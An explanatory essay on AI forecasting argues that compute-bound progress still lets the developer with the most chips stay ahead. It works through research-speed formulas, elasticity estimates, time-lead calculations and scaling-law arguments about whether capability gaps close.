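# Why compute-bound AI progress may still favor the developer with the most compute

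## What it means for AI progress to be limited by compute

Compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. Today's AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting billions of internal numbers. They do enormous amounts of arithmetic both when they learn and when people use them, and the supply of compute grows only as fast as people can build chip factories, data centers and power plants.

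Some people who think about the future of AI are reassured by the idea that compute limits progress. If it does, they reason, no company can get far ahead through clever software alone, so the leading developers will stay roughly level. The premise of this parity argument is plausible, but whether the conclusion follows depends on who has the chips.

### Counting chips

Developers use chips of many makes and ages, so adding up their computing power requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 data-center chip. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, bases the conversion on 8-bit operations, which are arithmetic on low-precision numbers. It divides the number of these operations a chip can theoretically perform each second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 chip is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it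 counts as about two-thirds of an H100e. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about two and a half.

Companies often describe their data centers by electrical power instead, in gigawatts. How much computing a gigawatt supports depends on the age of the chips. Epoch AI's model estimates that an installed H100 draws about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090. At those rates, a gigawatt supports roughly 690,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) if the chips are all H100s, and 1.2 million if they are all GB200s. OpenAI, which had a mix of chip generations, reported about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

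Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts global AI compute at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's January 2026 report on the release, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, puts the power demand at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption.

The H100e unit measures only peak arithmetic performance. Nvidia's H800 matches the H100 on this measure but moves data more slowly, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that developers get less useful work out of it. A count in H100e can therefore overstate how much useful work a fleet of chips like the H800 can do.

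### What developers do with them

Developers use their chips to conduct research, train models and run those models for their products, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Research means experiments, mostly shorter runs that test which ideas are worth building into the next model. Running a finished model is called inference. Developers can use inference themselves as well as provide it to customers, for example by having their own models write code or plan experiments.

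Final training runs get most of the public attention but account for a small share of research spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute (experiments and training together) in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final runs behind released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they found shares of about 23% and 12%. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than a big training run does. Even so, experiments took up most of OpenAI's chips in 2024, even counting those used for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

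This split matters for parity because what a company learns from its experiments spreads to other companies. A company that learns which ideas worked for the leader can skip much of the search and needs less compute to get the same results. If so, we should see followers devoting a larger share of their R&D compute to final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu do not think three companies are enough to settle the question.

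AI progress is compute-bound when the available compute limits its speed, so that more or better researchers, human or AI, add little. For example, a lab might have a hundred ideas for improving how its models learn, but only enough chips to test two a week. Hiring fifty more researchers would add ideas to the list without speeding up the testing, whereas doubling the number of chips would let the lab test four a week.

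Progress is software-bound when better algorithms and more research effort can speed it up on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose an engineer rewrites the training code so that the same chips finish the same model in half the time. The lab's effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) has doubled without any new chips. More engineers looking for such savings would find them sooner. Real research is partly compute-bound and partly software-bound, so the two terms mark the ends of a range.

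### The parity argument and its missing premise

The argument grew out of an old dispute about "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long debate on the subject in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability". "Fast" here means weeks or hours, and "local" means that a single system pulls away from everybody else. Hanson found the second claim hardest to accept. In his view, intelligence is a large collection of separate skills and tools, teams that improve one of them usually sell access to it, and good software ideas often have to wait until hardware is cheap enough to use them. On this view, growth may speed up a great deal, but it does so across the economy.

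A more recent version of the argument centers on compute. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the rapid-progress scenario AI 2027, describes this version in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) before arguing against it. In his account, sceptics expect compute to keep AI from improving too quickly, and factors such as regulation and the time needed to build factories to keep it from changing the economy too quickly. AI would get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the result to get a little smarter still, leading to a gradual takeoff over decades.

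That conclusion is about speed. Alexander moved from "gradual" to "nobody in charge" in an earlier post, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, about a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a slow takeoff. A takeoff is slow in this sense if the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. In a fast takeoff, Alexander wrote, whoever has the first such AI controls the process. In a slow one, he expected ordinary political and economic competition to decide the outcome, "with the exception of a few big actors" such as the American and Chinese governments and perhaps companies of Google's size.

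Put together, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Better AI comes from training runs and experiments, and both use up compute.
2. On a fixed stock of chips, extra research effort soon adds little, even when AI does the research.
3. So no developer can race ahead through software alone. It has to wait for more chips.
4. Chips arrive gradually, from factories and power plants that a large part of the economy has to build and supply.
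5. So AI developers will stay roughly level.

Steps 1 to 4 describe what limits any one developer or the world as a whole, but step 5 compares developers with each other. To reach step 5, the argument needs the premise, usually unstated, that rivals have similar amounts of compute or can soon get them.

If AI progress depends mainly on chips and little on talent, a developer with four times its rival's chips has an advantage that the rival cannot make up with cleverer researchers. The more strictly compute-bound progress is, the more closely developers' ranking should follow how many chips they have. Rivals could reduce the leader's advantage by copying its ideas, but they would still need chips to train models using those ideas.

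The premise was easy to overlook in the older debate. Hanson was arguing against a small project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, and Christiano, in a 2019 exchange with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that out-computing everyone else combined would take spending on the scale of states. Today's leading companies are much larger than the project Hanson had in mind. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used somewhat under 4 million of the 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Alexander's "few big actors" are mostly the ones that can pay for enormous numbers of chips.

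Most of the published disagreement is about step 2. Alexander replies to the sceptics that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. The sceptics answer that finding better algorithms requires experiments that use compute. Alexander grants that this is partly right but thinks small gains are still possible. For example, AI researchers could think faster than human ones. When the AI 2027 team asked human researchers how much AI help would speed up their work without more compute, most said somewhat. The team estimates that these gains would compound and lead to superintelligence in about a year, but a survey about a hypothetical is weak evidence for that estimate. Even a reader who fully agrees with the sceptics about step 2 still has no reason to accept step 5.

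Some summaries of the field also treat slow AI progress as if it meant a level contest between developers. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, sorts informed opinion into two camps. The "faster" camp stresses feedback from better algorithms and expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. The "slower" camp, many of them economists, stresses chips and robots and expects 5 to 20 years of accelerating progress. A table lists concentration of power among the main worries for the faster camp. For the slower camp, it instead lists gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence.

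Yet the models used by those who expect slower progress do not show that developers will keep pace with one another. Their standard example is GATE, Epoch AI's model of an economy that keeps reinvesting in computer hardware. On its default assumptions, output doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after fifteen, with 500 billion AI workers. GATE projects growth in the world's total compute but not how developers divide it. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu hold a similar position in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). They doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen but expect explosive growth across the economy, which is also a forecast about totals rather than individual developers.

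### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, takes more care over who would end up with power. It distinguishes three ways in which better AI can lead to still better AI:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software. The main delay is the time it takes to train a new model, about three months.
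- In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies like Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and the toolmaker ASML. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and print the chips, which takes many months.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. That takes years.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the loops to start in this order, with the earlier ones still running when the later ones begin. They call an explosion driven by software alone a software explosion, one that takes both software and chip technology an AI-technology explosion, and one that takes all three loops a full-stack explosion.

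Whether a loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on its returns to research effort. If doubling the effort more than doubles the output, each doubling comes sooner than the last. For software, the central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research effort, or about 2.3 times the output for twice the effort. The range runs from 0.4, at which the loop would clearly fizzle out, to 3.6.

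| | Software explosion | AI-technology explosion | Full-stack explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay | Months | Many months | Years |
| Chance that progress accelerates | About 50% | About 75% | About 90% |
| Room to grow before physical limits | 10¹² times | 10¹⁸ times | 10²³ times |
| Who controls it | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip supply chain | Owners of chips, algorithms, the supply chain and much of industry |
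| Countries likely to take part | United States | United States and allies such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan | Those, plus China, the Gulf states and many others |
| Concentration of power | Potentially very concentrated | More distributed | Broadly distributed |

Forethought labels the numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The table supports the parity argument less than it first seems to. If progress is compute-bound, the software loop cannot accelerate by itself, so the world needs the slower loops and power spreads out. Power spreads because many companies and countries own part of the machinery that makes chips, and a leading developer would need their cooperation. This has little to do with equal chip stocks, and while it may well restrain the leader, it does not raise the second-placed developer to the leader's level.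 The owners of AI chips and algorithms also appear in every column.

Compute also matters when progress comes entirely from software. Whoever owns the most AI chips and starts with the best algorithms, the three write, can run the faster software explosion and reach more advanced capabilities first. So a large advantage in chips helps a developer whether progress is compute-bound or software-bound. In one of their scenarios, a rapid software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold before running out, and slow growth through chips and factories follows. The developer that did best during the explosion would enter the compute-bound period ahead.

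### Speed, position and the gap

The parity argument conflates how fast the field moves, who is ahead, and whether the gap grows. Suppose a leader has 4 million H100-equivalents, a rival has 1 million, and their software is equally good. The field moves quickly if both double their compute every year, and slowly if both increase it by a tenth. In either case, the leader stays ahead and still has four times the rival's compute.

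Falling behind matters more when AI progress is faster. Alexander estimated in 2025 that the best freely available models trailed the leading companies by a year or two, and pointed out that an intelligence explosion might take no longer than that. A rival one year behind would then miss most of it. In a gradual takeoff, the same delay would do the rival much less harm. This is the soundest part of the parity argument, but it doesn't establish that the delay will stay short.

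The gap between the leading developer and its rivals widens only if the leader grows faster. Robin Hanson's *AI Go Foom* (2008) makes this point in its summary of Yudkowsky's case: "a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins". When progress is compute-bound, AI can't achieve a faster growth rate by improving its own software on the chips it already has, but a developer can still achieve one by buying chips faster than everyone else. 80,000 Hours describes a possible feedback loop in which more compute lets a company run more and better AI workers, the workers bring in more revenue, and the revenue pays for more chips.

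## How compute turns into faster AI research

A developer with extra chips can train larger models, run more experiments or put more AI workers on its research. These uses speed up progress in different ways, and they compete for the same chips.

The most direct use of compute is to train a larger model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses data on past models to estimate how capability responds to training compute. The estimate implies that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. A more capable model can also help build its successor, for example by generating training data.

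Researchers typically test a change by training models with and without it and comparing the results. Small tests take little compute but can mislead, because some ideas help more at larger scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. A lab with only enough compute for small tests might underrate such an idea.

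AI agents write code, monitor training runs and find bugs. At OpenAI, they have become a large use of compute within a few months. The median researcher there used a little over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August, at customer prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October 2026 that had risen to $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over 250 working days, this comes to $600,000, well above the roughly $350,000 that Epoch AI gives as typical yearly pay for a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI presumably runs the agents for less than the list price.

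OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI links the rise to its agents but notes that its compute had also grown a great deal. It calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### How developers divide their R&D compute

The table below turns Denain and Wu's percentages for final training runs into dollar amounts. The periods differ slightly between companies.

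| Company | Period | R&D compute | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% (about $480 million) | About $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% (about $32 million) | About $109 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% (about $27 million) | About $189 million |

"Everything else" is mostly experiments, but it also includes generating training data and training unreleased models. OpenAI spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai on final training runs and 24 times as much on everything else. It spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs and 41 times as much on everything else. Comparing only final training runs would therefore understate OpenAI's advantage in research.

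These figures are rough. Epoch AI built the OpenAI total from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion for 2024. The Chinese companies' totals come from their stock-market filings, but the cost of their final training runs is estimated. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models.

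Developers also need chips to serve customers, so their total chip count overstates the compute available for research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference for customers in 2025.

### A formula for research speed

Economists who study automated AI research often use this formula:

R = (aK^p + (1 − a)L^p)^(1/p)

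R is the speed of research, K is research compute, and L is research labor, human or AI. The weight of compute is a, which is between 0 and 1. How easily compute and labor can replace each other depends on p, which is at most 1. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p). Plenty of labor can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above one, but for only part of the shortage if it is below one, which happens when p is negative.

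If p is negative and AI makes research labor abundant, L^p shrinks toward zero as L grows, so the labor term drops out of the formula. This leaves (aK^p)^(1/p), which equals a^(1/p) × K, a ceiling on research speed that is proportional to compute. If two developers have the same a and p and both have abundant AI labor, the ratio of their research speeds equals the ratio of their compute.

The table below shows this calculation for a leader with 2 units of compute and a rival with 1. Both have the same amount of labor, and a is one half. The rival's speed with one unit of labor is set to 1.

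| Labor at each developer | Elasticity 2/3 (p = −0.5): leader, rival | Leader's advantage | Elasticity 2 (p = 0.5): leader, rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37, 1 | 1.37 times | 1.46, 1 | 1.46 times |
| 100 | 6.1, 3.3 | 1.86 times | 32.6, 30.3 | 1.08 times |
| 10,000 | 7.8, 3.9 | 1.98 times | 2,571, 2,550 | 1.01 times |
| Unlimited | 8, 4 | 2 times | No ceiling | Approaches 1 |

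If two developers each have 1 unit of compute, but one has 10,000 units of labor and the other has 100, the first works only 19% faster with the lower elasticity, but 84 times faster with the higher one. So the parity argument is at least right that a hard compute limit stops a leader from pulling far ahead through better AI researchers alone.

But the same limit means that compute determines the ranking. At the lower elasticity, the rival cannot exceed a speed of 4, however good its researchers are. The leader passes that speed with about 12 units of labor.

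The formula measures research effort, and progress may rise more slowly than effort. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) allows for diminishing returns when many researchers work in parallel. If progress rises with the square root of effort, twice the effort gives only about 1.4 times the progress. Ideas may also get harder to find as software improves, and the leader would reach the harder ones first. Both effects shrink the leader's advantage, but the leader stays ahead.

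### AI workers need chips too

The table gives both developers the same amount of labor. That is fair for human researchers, whom a smaller company can hire, but AI workers run on compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI workers equals the developer's inference compute times the quality of its algorithms, divided by the compute one worker needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats AI research labor as supplied by compute.

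If two developers have equally good software and divide their chips in the same way, the one with twice the chips has twice the experiments and twice the AI workers. Under the formula, its research is then exactly twice as fast at any elasticity, so the near-tie in the right-hand columns disappears.

The elasticity still determines whether better software can make up for fewer chips. Suppose the leader has 2 units of experimental compute and 200 AI workers. The rival has half as many chips for each purpose, but its software runs four times as many workers per chip, so it has 1 unit of experimental compute and 400 workers. At an elasticity of 2, the rival does research 1.8 times as fast as the leader. At an elasticity of 2/3, it does research only 55% as fast. If the elasticity is low, the rival therefore loses its best chance of overtaking the leader with better software.

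### What the estimates say

Nobody has measured this elasticity well for AI research. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson starts from studies of labor and capital in other industries, which put p between −1.2 and −0.15. If a is one half, unlimited labor would speed up research by between 2 and 100 times. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7, which would limit the speedup to about 6 times.

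Davidson thinks these figures are too low for AI. The studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labor to capital, whereas AI could multiply research labor by thousands. They also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that making every researcher as good as a company's best would speed up progress sixfold. Abundant AI labor could also find ways to get more out of each chip, such as designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early.

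His best guess is that p is between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times or higher. That guess depends heavily on his judgment that a ceiling below 10 times is implausible, which he formed partly by talking to AI researchers. He acknowledges that someone who finds a low ceiling believable has little reason to accept his range.

Even if Davidson is right, compute starts to affect which developer is ahead long before research reaches its speed ceiling. If p = −0.2 and both developers get a thousand times more labor, the rival's research runs about 10 times faster than before, still far below its ceiling of 32 times. At that point, a leader with twice the rival's compute does research 1.7 times as fast as the rival.

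Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from AI companies' choices. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they compared each company's research compute per employee with the price of labor relative to compute. If companies switch strongly toward compute when it becomes relatively cheap, compute and labor are good substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, far above one.

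They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

### Why the size of experiments matters

The two estimates use the same data but define the scarce input differently. Suppose a lab's research chips can do 100 units of computation a month and its largest model took 100 units to train. The lab can run 100 tests a month, each using 1% of the computation that model took. If the next model takes 1,000 units and each test still has to use 1% of the full amount, the same chips can run only 10 tests a month.

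During the period Whitfill and Wu studied, computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies also spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If raw computation is the input that matters, they were replacing labor with compute as it got cheaper. But if research depends on near-frontier experiments, they were paying more and more for experiments that labor could not replace. Better algorithms do not remove this problem, because they improve the experiments and the next big training run equally.

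Davidson doubts that research depends on near-frontier experiments, because labs may be able to learn what they need from tests that use a shrinking fraction of their compute. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were a true bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but a weaker one against a milder limit, since the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years and that growth may have hidden the effect.

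If experiments need more compute as frontier models grow, a developer with less compute will find it harder to catch up. A rival with half the leader's compute that wants to build equally large models can run only half as many relevant tests. To run as many tests as the leader, it would have to build models half the size.

Whitfill and Wu's numbers cannot show which view is right. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. Their frontier-experiments model is supposed to explain how companies choose this ratio, but the estimate assumes it is constant. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. One third also looks low beside Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which everything other than the final training runs cost about nine times as much as those runs. An error in the ratio would not bias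 the results if it were constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time.

The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of method and data. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below one, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. When they used only data from 2020 onward, it was 1.49, with a wide margin of error. The frontier-experiments estimate stayed near or below zero in all of these checks, but it relies on the same assumption about research compute.

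Newer work has not resolved the disagreement. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, described those findings as inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, does not model limits on experimental and training compute.

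Company budgets provide another way to estimate how much compute contributes to research. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, an input's share of that budget determines how much research effort rises when the company adds more of it. For an input that makes up 70% of the budget, 1% more of it raises research effort by 0.7%. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. Excluding estimated spending on final training runs, compute makes up about 70% of the remaining total at both companies.

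At that rate, a developer that doubled its research compute and kept the same staff would get roughly 1.6 times the research effort. The estimate is crude, since some staff don't do research and the companies may misjudge what compute is worth. It applies only to today's mix of chips and people. As AI labor becomes abundant, the advantage from doubling compute alone would rise toward twofold if p is negative and shrink if p is positive.

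## How large a lead a given compute advantage buys

The importance of a chip advantage is easier to judge as a time lead, which is how long a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability.

### From a compute ratio to a time lead

Suppose two developers have equally good software, and the leader has r times the rival's compute. The rival reaches the leader's present position once its own effective compute has grown r-fold. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

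time lead = log(r) / log(g) years

When g is 10, the lead in years is log10(r). A leader with 1.46 times the rival's compute is then about 2 months ahead, one with 2.8 times is about 5 months ahead, and one with 10 times is 12 months ahead. Because the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, a hundredfold advantage gives a lead of only two years.

Nobody knows g well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Estimates of software progress vary far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table combines several of these values with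 fivefold growth in training compute.

| Software progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Lead from 1.46 times the compute | From 2.8 times | From 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 2.0 months | 5.4 months | 12 months |
| 6 times | 30 times | 1.3 months | 3.6 months | 8.1 months |
| 10 times | 50 times | 1.2 months | 3.2 months | 7.1 months |
| 50 times | 250 times | 0.8 months | 2.2 months | 5.0 months |

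Test scores suggest that effective compute is growing at the slower end of the estimated range. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, so this rise is equivalent to 3.1 doublings a year, or growth of about 8.6 times. If effective compute had grown fiftyfold a year, the index should have risen by about 25 points a year. Tenfold annual growth is therefore a reasonable working figure.

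*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If every developer doubled its pace, g would rise from 10 to 100 and a tenfold compute advantage would be worth 6 months instead of 12. The capability gap would stay the same, because each month would bring twice as much progress. If only the leader sped up, the rival would still need 12 months to reach the leader's present level, and in that time the leader would make as much progress as it used to make in two years.

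### When each developer has to find its own software

A developer with more compute can run more experiments, so its software should also improve faster. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation. It can be written as

growth of A = k × K^m × A^(−b)

A is the efficiency of the software, K is research compute, and k is a constant. "Growth" means the proportional rate of increase. The exponent m measures how strongly extra compute speeds up software progress, and b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

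If compute grows at a steady rate, software eventually does too. K^m and A^b must then grow equally fast, because otherwise the right-hand side would keep rising or falling. On a logarithmic scale, software therefore ends up growing m/b times as fast as compute.

Now take two developers whose compute grows at the same rate. Their software ends up growing at the same rate as well, so

K1^m × A1^(−b) = K2^m × A2^(−b)

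and rearranging gives

A1/A2 = (K1/K2)^(m/b)

The leader keeps its software advantage, but the size of that advantage is limited. The leader reaches the harder ideas first, which slows its progress until its software improves no faster than the rival's.

For example, let m and b both equal 1, and let both developers' compute grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year. They start with equally efficient software, but the leader has just acquired twice the rival's compute. At first, the leader's software improves at twice the rival's rate. It is 1.44 times as efficient as the rival's after six months, 1.68 times after a year and 1.9 times after two years, and the ratio approaches 2 but never reaches it.

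The leader then has twice the compute and nearly twice the software efficiency, which gives it almost four times the effective compute. In general, a compute ratio of r becomes an effective-compute ratio of r^(1 + m/b), and the time lead grows by a factor of 1 + m/b. The next table assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

| Software | Lead from 1.46 times the compute | From 2.8 times | From 10 times |
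|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at both developers | 2 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| Found separately, m/b = 0.4 | 3 months | 8 months | 17 months |
| Found separately, m/b = 1 | 4 months | 11 months | 24 months |
| Found separately, m/b = 3.6 | 9 months | 25 months | 55 months |

The values 0.4 and 3.6 are the ends of the range for the returns to software research in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* That range describes the returns to research labor, so it is only a rough guide to the returns to compute. Past growth rates provide another estimate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software efficiency has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Compared with fivefold growth in training compute, this implies an m/b of about 0.8, while Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold software progress implies 1.4. Both figures are probably too high, because some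 of the progress came from growth in the number of researchers. A value near 1 is plausible, but the evidence is too weak for a precise estimate.

Once growth is steady in this model, the rival's software is as good as the leader's was when the leader had the same amount of compute. The leader's time lead is therefore the time the rival's compute takes to grow r-fold. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold advantage gives a 17-month lead. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for quarterly sales of AI computing power, the lead is 30 months. The slow chip supply that the parity argument relies on to hold the leader back also means that rivals take longer to catch up.

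These results assume that nobody copies software. Copying shrinks the software part of the lead, and if it were instant and complete, the lead would fall to the figures in the table's first row. Epoch AI points out that the leader can also copy its rivals' ideas.

The other main assumption is that compute grows equally fast at both developers. If the leader's compute grows faster, perhaps because its success brings in money for more chips, the software ratio can grow without limit. If the rival's grows faster, the lead shrinks and eventually reverses. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If OpenAI were spending twice as much as Anthropic, it would lose that advantage in about two and a half years at those rates.

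Developers also differ in how well they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute and test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and found large differences in efficiency even between models from the same company. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Differences of this size could easily hide a twofold compute advantage.

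Compute matters more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues credit training compute with 77% of the performance of the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% of the performance of the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. This breakdown covers only two models, and the data end when reasoning models were still new, but it suggests that the time-lead formula is more reliable for a tenfold compute advantage than for a twofold one.

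### The case that extra compute buys less and less

A time lead matters less if the leader's models are barely better than the rival's. Researchers often measure a language model by its loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Loss falls with training compute according to a power law:

L = A × C^(−α) + L0

Here C is effective training compute, A is now a constant, and L0 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 0.155 for α. With that value, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss. If that loss starts at 1, it falls to 0.70, then 0.49, then 0.34, so each step lowers it by less than the one before.

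Gundlach and colleagues use this law to compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on training. Both start with the same budget, but the frontier developer multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both developers, cheaper hardware multiplies effective compute by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of about 3.9 a year, and the frontier developer's by a factor of about 14.

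The difference in loss first widens and then shrinks. With these numbers, it peaks after a little over three years, when the frontier developer is spending 70 times as much as the meek one. After ten years, it is spending about 340,000 times as much, but the difference in loss is less than half its peak. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even companies that scale up exponentially faster than others will eventually have little advantage in capability.

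Gundlach and colleagues' data only partly support this. Among models sold at similar prices, the best were catching up with the best models overall. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

The meek developer's time lag keeps growing in this model. After ten years, it has only the effective compute that the frontier developer had after about five. Their losses converge because loss has a floor, and the frontier developer is already close to it. A serious competitor would also increase its spending. If its spending grew at the same rate as the leader's, the difference in loss would shrink even faster, but its time lag would stay the same.

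### Why small differences in loss can matter

A small difference in per-step error rates becomes a large difference in success rates on long tasks. If a model fails each step of a task with probability ε, and any failure ruins the task, the longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use this relationship to revisit the "meek models" result, which several of them helped produce.

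Suppose the rival's model fails 1% of steps, the leader's fails 0.5%, and any failed step ruins the task. Half the time, they can finish tasks of about 69 and 138 steps, respectively. If both error rates then fall tenfold, to 0.1% and 0.05%, the difference between them also shrinks tenfold. But the models can now finish tasks of about 693 and 1,386 steps, so the difference in task length grows tenfold. Real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so task length is less tightly tied to the error rate than in this example.

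Reducing errors takes a lot of compute, however. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under the usual scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A leader with ten times the rival's compute and the same software would therefore complete tasks only about 1.4 times as long. The historical record looks more favorable to the leader. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's R&D compute and the length of software tasks its models could complete grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. But the growth in task length includes the effect of better software, and the similar growth rates are only weak evidence that more compute caused the longer task lengths.

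Fogelson and colleagues also worked out when the gap closes in general. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100, the gap eventually closes, even if one developer's compute keeps growing exponentially faster than the other's. On a measure without a limit, and with reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than log(log(C)), where C is compute. If the measure rises in proportion to log(C), the gap grows forever.

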